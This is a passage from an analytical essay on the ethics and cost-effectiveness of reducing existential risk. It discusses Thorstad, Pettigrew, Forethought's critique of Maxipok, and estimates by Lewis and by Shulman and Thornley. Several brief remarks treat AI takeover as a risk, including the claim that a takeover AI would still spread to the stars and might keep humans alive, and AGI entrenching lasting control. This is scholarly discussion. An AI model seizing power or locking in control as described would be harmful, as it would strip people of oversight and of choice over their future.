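The danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does on the first day, so she is better off enjoying the time she has.

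### High estimates of risk

People who work on existential risk often cite high estimates of it. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Thorstad argues that such figures on their own weaken the case for working on the problem, or at best make no difference, though one might naturally expect them to strengthen it.

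High estimates of the risk do not change the value of a programme that removes a given fraction of it, because r cancels, but they reduce the value of one that removes a given number of percentage points. If a programme lowers this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, the gain is 0.001 × v/r, which is 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century but only 0.005v if it is 20%. Someone who believes that the risk is high and will stay high should expect humanity to have a short future, so protecting that future is worth less.

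Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who believes both that risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also assume the time of perils hypothesis. He examines three reasons to expect the danger to end and finds none of them strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Thorstad asks how much this could reduce risk. If all countries acted as one, for instance, they would stop ignoring the harm that their risks impose on foreigners. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people each of them considers by at most 20. That is far less than the factor of 2,000 by which risk would shrink if it fell from 20% to 0.01%. His calculation covers only one kind of wisdom. Several kinds together might reduce risk more, but nobody has shown that they would.

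Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that, under certain conditions, existential risk falls towards zero as people get richer. In the model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. Richer people gain less wellbeing from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of the risk. Most people who give high estimates of the risk worry about engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, which depend on technology. Research on safety can also create danger. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while every country has an incentive to leave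 the cost to others.

The third hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A group that could engineer a pandemic to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are many millennia away, and the table shows that the programme is worth little if the danger lasts that long.

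Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that an advanced artificial intelligence might end the danger by putting one capable body in control of all the risks. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, because the argument gives people who expect such a system this century a reason to believe in a short time of perils, and his three objections do not address it. Those people would also need to show that a world under such control would be good.

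Believers in the time of perils have another answer. They do not need to think it probable. Suppose the analyst gives only a 1% chance to the version in which risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and 99% to constant risk at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v,

which is 21 times its value under constant risk. To bring it back near 0.1v, she would have to think the favourable version very unlikely indeed, and inconclusive arguments hardly justify that.

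This answer is strong against anyone who treats "probably false" as "false". But it also makes the case for the programme depend on a hopeful scenario that she considers improbable. If a 1% chance can count for so much, she has to include unfavourable scenarios too. A 1% chance of a safe future full of misery, equally long and as bad as the other is good, would cancel the 2v. She may have good reasons to think the happy future is more likely, but she needs to state them.

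### Corrections to published estimates

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines other writers' estimates. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and objects only to the calculations. The paper later appeared in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

His first objection is to a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it treats the reduction as a change in cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. If each century carries risk r_P, the cumulative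 risk over N centuries is

r_C = 1 − (1 − r_P)^N.

A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. So a seemingly tiny reduction in overall risk may require an enormous fall in the risk in every century, and people alive now can do little about the risk in most of them.

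The second objection concerns background risk, the risk from every source that a programme does not address. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life. If the biological risk is 2% a century, the programme saves

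0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 2 trillion years of life,

at 12.5 cents each. Thorstad points out that another catastrophe might end that future anyway. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to about $50 per year of life. If the programme lowers biological risk only in its own century, the cost is $250. He takes $100 as a rough benchmark for the best work in global health, so biosecurity goes from 800 times cheaper than the benchmark to two and a half times more expensive.

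Much of this repeats the dispute about the time of perils. If the total risk is 20% this century and 0.01% a century afterwards, the programme that affects only this century's biological risk costs about 20 cents per year of life, close to the original estimate. Thorstad is right that Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out something important, but including it does not by itself make biosecurity poor value for money.

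The third objection is that writers confuse the number of people a region could support with the number who will live there. William MacAskill has pictured five million groups of ten billion people still to come, assuming Earth's population stays at ten billion for another 500 million years. But birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around the end of this century. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, or two to three of MacAskill's groups, even if no catastrophe happens. Extinction would then prevent far fewer future lives, and on the total view raising the birth rate might be more valuable than preventing extinction.

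These projections run for centuries beyond any evidence about fertility. Thorstad doubts that groups with high birth rates will come to make up most of the population, or that technology will make raising children much easier. Fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. He also tests a far more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney found that spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk is better than spending it on global health if later extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumes that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending out settlers, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

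*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, gives two reasons to think the future may be longer than he allows. The first comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed constant at even 0.01% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be practically zero, so anyone who agrees with Beckstead must give substantial weight to futures in which the risk keeps falling.

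The other reason is that constant risk may be much lower than many people think. Nicholas Stern, an economist known for his review of climate policy, used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which Yew-Kwang Ng suggests was at least ten times too high. Stern's figure comes to about 10% a century and Ng's to about 1%. In the simple model, surviving this century is worth about 10v with Stern's figure and 100v with Ng's. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average those values to get 55v, which is what a constant risk of about 1.8% a century would give. That risk is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because the long futures contribute most of the value.

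The same thing happens with population. If there is a 1% chance that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives is the right number, then the expected number is at least 10¹⁴, whatever the population turns out to be in the other 99% of cases. Thorstad can reply that nobody knows whether that chance is 1% or one in a billion. (Something similar can happen between moral theories, where a theory with low credence outweighs the others.) His corrections therefore weaken single estimates presented as conservative more than they weaken an argument that openly relies on a small chance of a vast future, though that argument is harder to check and easier to exaggerate.

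### Which assumptions matter most

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, has extended Ord's model. Its technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* by Muñoz Morán, lets risk follow more complicated paths over time, varies how long a reduction in risk lasts, and adds new patterns of growth in the value of later centuries. Rethink Priorities concludes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few sets of assumptions, and that this value varies so much between scenarios that no single estimate deserves much confidence.

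The simpler formulas in *High risk, low reward* show roughly how much is at stake. The example is again a programme that removes a tenth of a 20% risk this century, with one or two assumptions changed at a time. If value grows linearly, the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on, while under quadratic growth they are worth 4v and 9v.

| Later risk | Other assumptions | Value of the programme |
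|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | None | 0.1v |
| Stays at 20% | Linear growth in value | 0.5v |
| Stays at 20% | The programme also removes a tenth of the risk in every later century | 0.6v |
| Stays at 20% | Quadratic growth in value | 4.5v |
| Falls to 0.01% | None | 200v |
| Falls to 0.01% | Linear growth in value | 2,000,000v |

How risk changes later matters most here, partly because it determines how much the other assumptions matter. Linear growth multiplies the programme's value by 10,000 if the risk falls, but only by five if it stays at 20%, because humanity would then probably not survive to the richer centuries. The last row rests on the generous assumption that value grows for as long as humanity survives, which a shrinking population could easily prevent.

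The persistence row is more surprising, because even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century makes a short future only slightly longer. A 90% reduction in every century would be worth only 45v, less than a quarter of the value of a 10% reduction this century if the danger then ends.

The first thing for the analyst to investigate is therefore whether risk will fall, how soon and how far. A good argument about that could change the programme's score a thousandfold, while a year spent refining her estimate of this century's risk might hardly change it.

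### Aversion to risk

All of these results assume that people should maximise expected value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) keeps the total view but drops that assumption. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes.

Buchak's method starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak instead uses R(p), a function representing the person's attitude to risk. Pettigrew takes R(p) = p^1.5 as an example of moderate risk aversion. Suppose a birdwatcher with this attitude can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected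 value, at 50. But 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35, so its risk-weighted value is about 35, less than the 49 she is sure of at the first, and she chooses the first.

Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. In the long futures, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
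| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

An imaginary charity, the Happy Future Fund, lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. A donation raises expected value by about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years of life, so the donation is far better by this measure.

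With Buchak's weights the result reverses. The long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and raising that to the power of 1.5 gives a weight of about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future is the worst outcome, so we find its weight by raising the chance of avoiding it to the same power and subtracting the result from 1, which gives about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but it now has nearly five times the weight. Preventing extinction makes both slightly more likely, and the added chance of misery counts for more. Doing nothing therefore beats the Happy Future Fund, and a second imaginary charity that works towards a painless end for humanity beats both.

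Pettigrew does not urge anyone to act on this result. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the total view or the moral theory behind it, and he takes no side. But he argues that the result also applies to people who are not averse to risk. He imagines eight roped climbers, three of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury for the summit. The leader cannot consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If people who choose for others should give extra weight to the cautious, then even a funder who is not averse to risk should be cautious when deciding about the future of humanity.

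The argument requires miserable futures to be about as bad as the best futures are good, likely enough to matter, and more likely when extinction is less likely. The result is also sensitive to the numbers used. The Happy Future Fund would come out ahead again if the chance of the long miserable future were 1 in 30 million instead of 1 in 10 million, with the rest of the table essentially unchanged, or if the exponent were 1.4 instead of 1.5. Pettigrew shows that his result survives large changes in the probability of extinction, but it depends most on the probability of a billion years of misery, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of three.

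Without the miserable future, extinction would be the worst outcome in the table, and more caution would never make it right to hasten extinction. Rethink Priorities reports that aversion to bad outcomes makes people more inclined to work on existential risk, because they are more motivated to avoid catastrophe. Its disagreement with Pettigrew comes largely from what each model treats as the worst case. Rethink Priorities also describes a different kind of caution, aversion to making no difference. People who have it dislike spending money that will probably achieve nothing, so they tend to favour helping people who already exist over a small chance of saving a large future.

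Pettigrew considers the objection that the Happy Future Fund could also improve the future it protects. He answers that the other charity could spend part of its money in the same way. With an exponent of 1.5, a modest improvement would put the Happy Future Fund ahead, but with 1.7 the fund would need a much larger one.

A better reply is that a cautious donor has an option neither charity offers. Hastening extinction makes the miserable future less likely only by making every long future less likely, including the happy one. A programme that made the miserable future less likely by the same proportion, and made better futures more likely instead, would be better than hastening extinction, however risk-averse the donor is. It might, for example, try to prevent permanent dictatorship, which already counts as an existential catastrophe. Its cost is unknown, and such work may be much harder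 than preventing a pandemic. But if it is feasible at all, Pettigrew's argument gives a cautious believer in the total view a reason to change which existential risks she works on, rather than to welcome extinction.

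## If every future person counts: survival or a better future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that these effects are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. If the analyst accepts the strong version, and the danger ends soon enough for the future to be very long, she can try to make that future more likely or make it better if it comes.

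For such choices, Bostrom proposes Maxipok, the rule that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a future in which people achieve 60% of what they could have is no worse than one in which they achieve all of it, provided neither counts as a catastrophe.

In an e-mail to Nick Beckstead, Bostrom stated when this simplification is reasonable. Beckstead (2013) had argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that an existential catastrophe is just the extreme case of a trajectory change, a lasting change in how the world develops. One of his smaller examples is the US Constitution, which could easily have been drafted differently and is now hard to change. He accepted that extinction would be far worse than slightly worse institutions, but not that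 this alone makes preventing extinction the better thing to work on.

Bostrom replied that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, but that weakening it far enough leaves only "do what is best", which helps no one. He thought the concept of existential risk was useful to the extent that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. If many plausible futures varied continuously between the two, people would need a more complicated calculation. He found the sharp division fairly plausible, because extinction is all-or-nothing and many civilisations that are good enough might approach the best possible course over time. He conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary with them.

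### Existential impact and trajectory impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi set out a version of that calculation in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies how to improve the long-term future. They compare any action x with a baseline b, in which the person wastes the time or money. The calculation needs four quantities:

- P_x is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if the person does x.
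- P_b is the same probability under the baseline.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no existential catastrophe happens.
- K_b is the same expected value under the baseline.

If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the action improves on the baseline by P_x K_x − P_b K_b. That difference splits into two parts:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

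The first part is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second part is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

In an invented example, the best possible future has a value of 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9, and the future that follows is worth 0.3 on average. Raising the chance by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Raising the average value by 0.01 adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, three times as much. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argues that the real situation is like this, because a surviving humanity will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. The calculation leaves out how hard each improvement is to make. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, judges that flourishing is a larger and more neglected problem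 than survival, but probably harder to make progress on.

The formula also assigns every catastrophe the same value, so replacing a billion years of misery with a painless extinction would have no existential or trajectory impact. Anyone who takes Pettigrew's long miserable future seriously therefore needs a third term for making catastrophes less bad.

### The world government case

Forethought uses a hypothetical case to show that Maxipok can recommend the wrong action. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate the 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

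Let K_b be 1 and ignore all other risks. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
- Overall impact: −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the world government, because it makes an OK outcome more likely, although the world would be better without it.

The result depends on the size of the loss, here 5%, but not on how long the future is, since making the future a million times more valuable multiplies both impacts by a million. If the loss were under 1%, Maxipok would be right to recommend the government. If the loss were 60%, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe by the more lenient of the two standards Greaves suggests, and Maxipok would be right to reject it. Maxipok gives the wrong answer when the loss outweighs the gain in safety but is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

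One counterexample cannot refute a rule of thumb, so Forethought tests the more exact claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, the claim might be that any action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact also has at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on preventing existential catastrophe. This is much stronger than Bostrom's claim. His rule could still be worth following if it usually led to good actions and if people who attempted the full calculation made worse mistakes.

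### Three reasons to expect two kinds of future

The strong claim would be plausible if, whatever anyone did, the value of the future would very probably fall in one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. If people can shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, and values within each cluster differ little, then almost all the good they can do for the long-term future comes from preventing catastrophe. The paper examines three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

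**Convergence.** Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value will go on to achieve 90%. One argument for this is that as people get richer, spending on themselves brings less and less extra satisfaction, while they may value each extra unit spent on doing good about as much as the last. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y, where x is spending on herself and y is spending on moral causes. She spends the first 100,000 on herself and everything beyond that on moral causes. If she has a billion, she spends 99.99% of it on moral causes, even though her moral motive is weak.

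Forethought replies that some selfish desires also have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems. Competition can also make desires limitless, since many people may each want to be the richest. People who spend almost everything on morality may have the wrong morality, and fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

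These replies show that convergence on the best society is far from guaranteed, but they don't show that intermediate futures are likely. A dictator who cares nothing for the good may well produce a future worth almost nothing, and a galaxy of temples may be worth little more. If so, both futures belong in the lower cluster, as Dichotomy predicts. A future of middling value requires someone to pursue the good in part, or to produce some of it by accident.

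**Bounded value.** The second reason is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. On one such view, the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is its total wellbeing and f always rises with W but never passes an upper limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose limit is 1. If W is 2, the value is about 0.96, so a future with ten times as much wellbeing adds less than 0.04. Most futures without a catastrophe would then be close to that limit.

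This view has some intuitive support. Imagine a hundred billion very happy people, free and at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

Forethought makes several objections to the bounded view. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world is not near it already. The view also makes the value of an action today depend on how well ancient Egyptians or distant aliens lived, since their wellbeing is part of W. And if W is already huge because the universe is full of aliens, people on Earth can change it only slightly. Over such a small change the curve is almost straight, so people who hold the bounded view should act much like people who think value has no limit. This last objection is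 weak if there are no aliens, because a settled galaxy could then hold far more people than had ever lived, and the curve would flatten as it filled.

The main objection concerns bad futures. Suppose the solar system will become a hell of suffering beings. A machine would, with probability p, end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins, and would otherwise make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, using the machine is right only when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 0.9. (The paper gives the condition as p below 0.1, which is correct only if p is the chance of the larger hell.) Anyone who accepts this reasoning for every size of hell thinks that badness has no limit. Terrible futures can then be worse than empty ones by very different amounts, and making a terrible future less terrible is a large gain that Maxipok ignores.

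Forethought goes further and argues that the bounded view might recommend extinction. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the happy world of a hundred billion people is near the upper limit, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of such a universe were above one in 10²². This argument relies on an extraordinarily small probability, and many people adopt bounded value to avoid letting such probabilities decide what to do. They could set a lower limit too, but they would then have to accept that, beyond some point, a larger hell is hardly any worse.

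**Superiority of the best uses.** The third reason is that the best way of using matter and energy may be vastly better than nearly all the others. Forethought calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If so, a civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost none of the value of one that did. For this reason to apply, Forethought requires that likely uses which do some good but fall short of near-best average less than roughly a thousandth of the value of near-best ones.

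Future people could reliably create valuable arrangements of matter even though almost every possible arrangement is worthless, just as car factories reliably make cars even though almost no possible arrangement of steel is a working car. The argument depends on what future people are likely to do, and there is little evidence about that. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints at very large differences in intensity. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that strong inputs produce only moderately stronger feelings.

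People's preferences about gambles also give some evidence. Someone might choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the guarantee doesn't seem to believe that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine such an experience, and natural selection didn't favor the capacity to feel the greatest joy possible for a mind. Forethought remains agnostic, so its case against the third reason relies on its two further arguments against Dichotomy in general.

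### Divided resources and divided beliefs

Different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose one group controls 30% of all resources and uses them to make valorium, the best possible use, while everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit. The future is then worth about 30% of the best possible future. The result is intermediate even though the best use of resources is far better than the rest. A small increase in the first group's share would improve the future even if it didn't prevent a catastrophe.

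This is Forethought's best argument, because it leads to intermediate futures even if the best uses are vastly superior. It is strongest when there are a few large groups. With millions of independent groups, the average may be hard to predict or change. A group that tries to increase its own share of the future also gives every other group a reason to resist, and each may be just as confident that its own values are best. By contrast, nearly everyone has some reason to help prevent extinction.

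The argument from uncertainty is simpler. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance to a theory on which futures are worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to one on which they could be worth anything in between. Her overall distribution isn't dichotomous, because it puts substantial probability on intermediate values. But the dichotomous theory might also imply much higher stakes. If its good futures are worth 10,000 instead of 100, it will dominate her calculation, and Maxipok may still be good advice.

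Forethought considers this reply for each of the three reasons and finds it most promising for the third. Some ways of putting moral theories on a common scale do imply that the best futures are better if valorium is vastly superior. But the same methods give more weight to a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than other uses, and still more to one on which it is ten billion times better. Unless credence in these theories falls as fast as the value they claim grows, the expected value has no upper limit. Forethought concludes that these methods give too much weight to extreme theories. That is a serious problem for the methods, but it doesn't establish the equal stakes that the simple averaging argument requires.

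### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Even if futures vary by degrees, Maxipok could still be right if nobody can predictably change where in that range the future falls. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes this worry. The effects of most actions fade within years, and the effects of still more fade over centuries, but human extinction looks like a clear exception.

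In the world government case, suppose the future lasts 10,000 centuries of equal value, but the government falls after ten. The loss is 0.05 × 10/10,000 = 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the 0.01 gained by preventing extinction. The government would be the worse choice only if it lasted more than 2,000 centuries.

Forethought's first reply is that the wash-out objection would not justify Maxipok. If dictatorships fade like everything else, only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, so the right rule would be to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. That rule gives no reason to prevent an artificial intelligence takeover, even one that killed every human, because the machines would carry on a civilisation that humans began. Ord's *The Precipice* ranks unaligned artificial intelligence as the greatest existential risk, so people who rely on the objection would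 have to give up a central part of existing work.

The second reply is that some arrangements could last, for two reasons. The first is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most of what human minds can do. Such a system could enforce a constitution, store exact copies of itself in many places, and check each copy against the original. Unlike human rulers, it need not die or change its mind. The second is the distance between stars. Attackers would struggle to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. Even a short dictatorship could matter if it lasted until artificial general intelligence or interstellar settlement became possible.

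Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, says lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. But neither mechanism has a precedent, and both depend on assumptions about technology that nobody can test yet. In the discussion under her post, Hutchinson suggests that later, faster spacecraft might overtake the first ones, which would make early settlement less decisive.

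Another participant, Vasco Grilo, argues more generally that a permanent arrangement doesn't imply that any one contribution to it made a permanent difference. Suppose the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. If other campaigners would have won it later, a donor who helped to win it may have brought it forward by only three to ten years. The same is true of survival if the danger never ends. Ben Millwood, also replying to Hutchinson, notes that people who expect the danger to end often expect space settlement to end it, and that distant settlements may also preserve the values and institutions their founders brought. It is therefore hard to be equally confident that survival will last and that nothing else will.

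### MacAskill's estimates

In that discussion, in May 2026, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation from Earth. He accepted that the second figure should be lower if it counts only predictable effects, but not low enough to change his conclusion.

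The first figure is so low because he counts far fewer outcomes as the end of the future than most people would. In his view, an artificial intelligence that took power would still spread to the stars, and if a pandemic killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remains habitable. He also puts the chance that humans would survive a takeover above 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more, because keeping some alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive would be enough. Others who replied to Hutchinson were less sure. Tristan Katz found the arguments that a takeover would lead to extinction quite compelling, and a reader called Jari asked whether the 1% allowed for mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or weapons not yet invented.

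The comparison can support only limited conclusions because it gives the probability of a change but not its size, and "meaningfully" could cover a wide range. A 1% chance of losing everything puts 0.01 of the future's value at stake. So does a 50% chance of an event that changes that value by 2%. If the event changes it by only 0.1%, the minimum for what Forethought calls a "grand challenge", the amount at stake falls to 0.0005.

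Maxipok has also always covered catastrophes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship or a worthless machine civilisation, and MacAskill's 50% could include these. If his figures are roughly right, they are good evidence against working only on extinction, but much weaker evidence against Maxipok. To refute Maxipok, he would need to show that a large share of that 50% consists of changes too small to be catastrophes, and that people can influence those changes.

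### A fourth option for the funder

The funder's table has no column for work of this kind. Forethought's suggestions include clauses that force governments to renew major treaties, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and rules that stop any one country or company from controlling the most powerful artificial intelligence. Suppose a programme of this sort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the future 2% better. With the future still worth 10 million units on the future-inclusive view, it scores

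0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,

or a little less after multiplying by the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe. That is a fifth of the existential risk programme's 1,000 and twenty times the health programme's 10. If the chance of success were 1 in 100, the new programme would score 2,000 and come first. If it stayed at 1 in 1,000 and the improvement had only a 5% chance of lasting, the score would fall to 10, level with health.

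## If present people, duties or suffering come first

The analyst gives other moral theories as much credence as the one on which every future person counts. On some of these theories, the number of people who might live in the far future adds nothing to the case for preventing extinction, and on others it counts against preventing it.

### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose that only people alive now count. An invented programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, it saves

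0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is well below GiveWell's $3,200 for doing as much good as saving a life in a poor country. With these numbers, existential risk comes first even though no future person is in the calculation.

However, counting lives rather than years of life makes the programme look better. A child who avoids malaria may gain 70 years, while the average person alive has 32.5 years left on a rough estimate. The table uses that estimate and shows how the results change if the programme is less effective.

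| Reduction in the chance that everyone dies | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 | $38 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 | $385 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 | $3,850 |

The programme is more cost-effective than Thorstad's global health benchmark of $100 per year of life only in the top row of the three, and the ranking changes when the reduction in extinction risk is about 0.004 points. Nobody can measure a grant's effect on that risk so precisely, so health's lead in the present-people row of the funder's table is only a guess.

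Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made an estimate of this kind and knew of no earlier one. He assumed 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, or 247 billion years of life. He put the risk of extinction over the century at 1%, spread evenly across the years, and assumed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it to 0.99%. A year's spending would then lower the chance of extinction by roughly one in a million, as in the bottom row of the table. Lewis used ranges for his inputs, and his model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200.

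That mean probably overstates the cost for a donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible. Lewis expects the billion dollars to save about 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year. The mean is higher because it includes scenarios in which the money achieves very little, so the cost per year is huge.

Both figures are far above $100. Lewis concludes that, on a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk is cost-effective and compares well with extra health spending in rich countries, but is unlikely to be the most cost-effective option. He also considers his inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on the far future. If we replace his 1% with the 19% median from the 2008 Oxford conference and keep the same proportional reduction, the $3,000 figure falls to about $160. A programme twice as effective would then beat the health benchmark.

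So on this view, a high estimate of the risk strengthens the case for reducing it. In Thorstad's model it did not, because a high risk also shortened the future that survival would save. Present people have only a few decades left to live, so later risk shortens their future much less.

The result also depends on which people count. If only people alive today count, the same reduction in risk is worth less in ten years, because some of them will have died and the people born since do not count. Lewis notes that this strict person-affecting view is therefore especially sensitive to risk in the near future. Broader person-affecting views include everyone who will exist whatever the donor does, so someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it eventually kills. These views give some weight to later dangers, but they still ignore the people who would exist only because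 humanity survived.

### A government's calculation

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to make a road safer. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

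"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Since fewer than nine billion people will be alive, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

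The measures they propose include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The calculation for the United States then runs as follows:

1. The whole package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
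3. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
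5. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, its present value is $646 billion.

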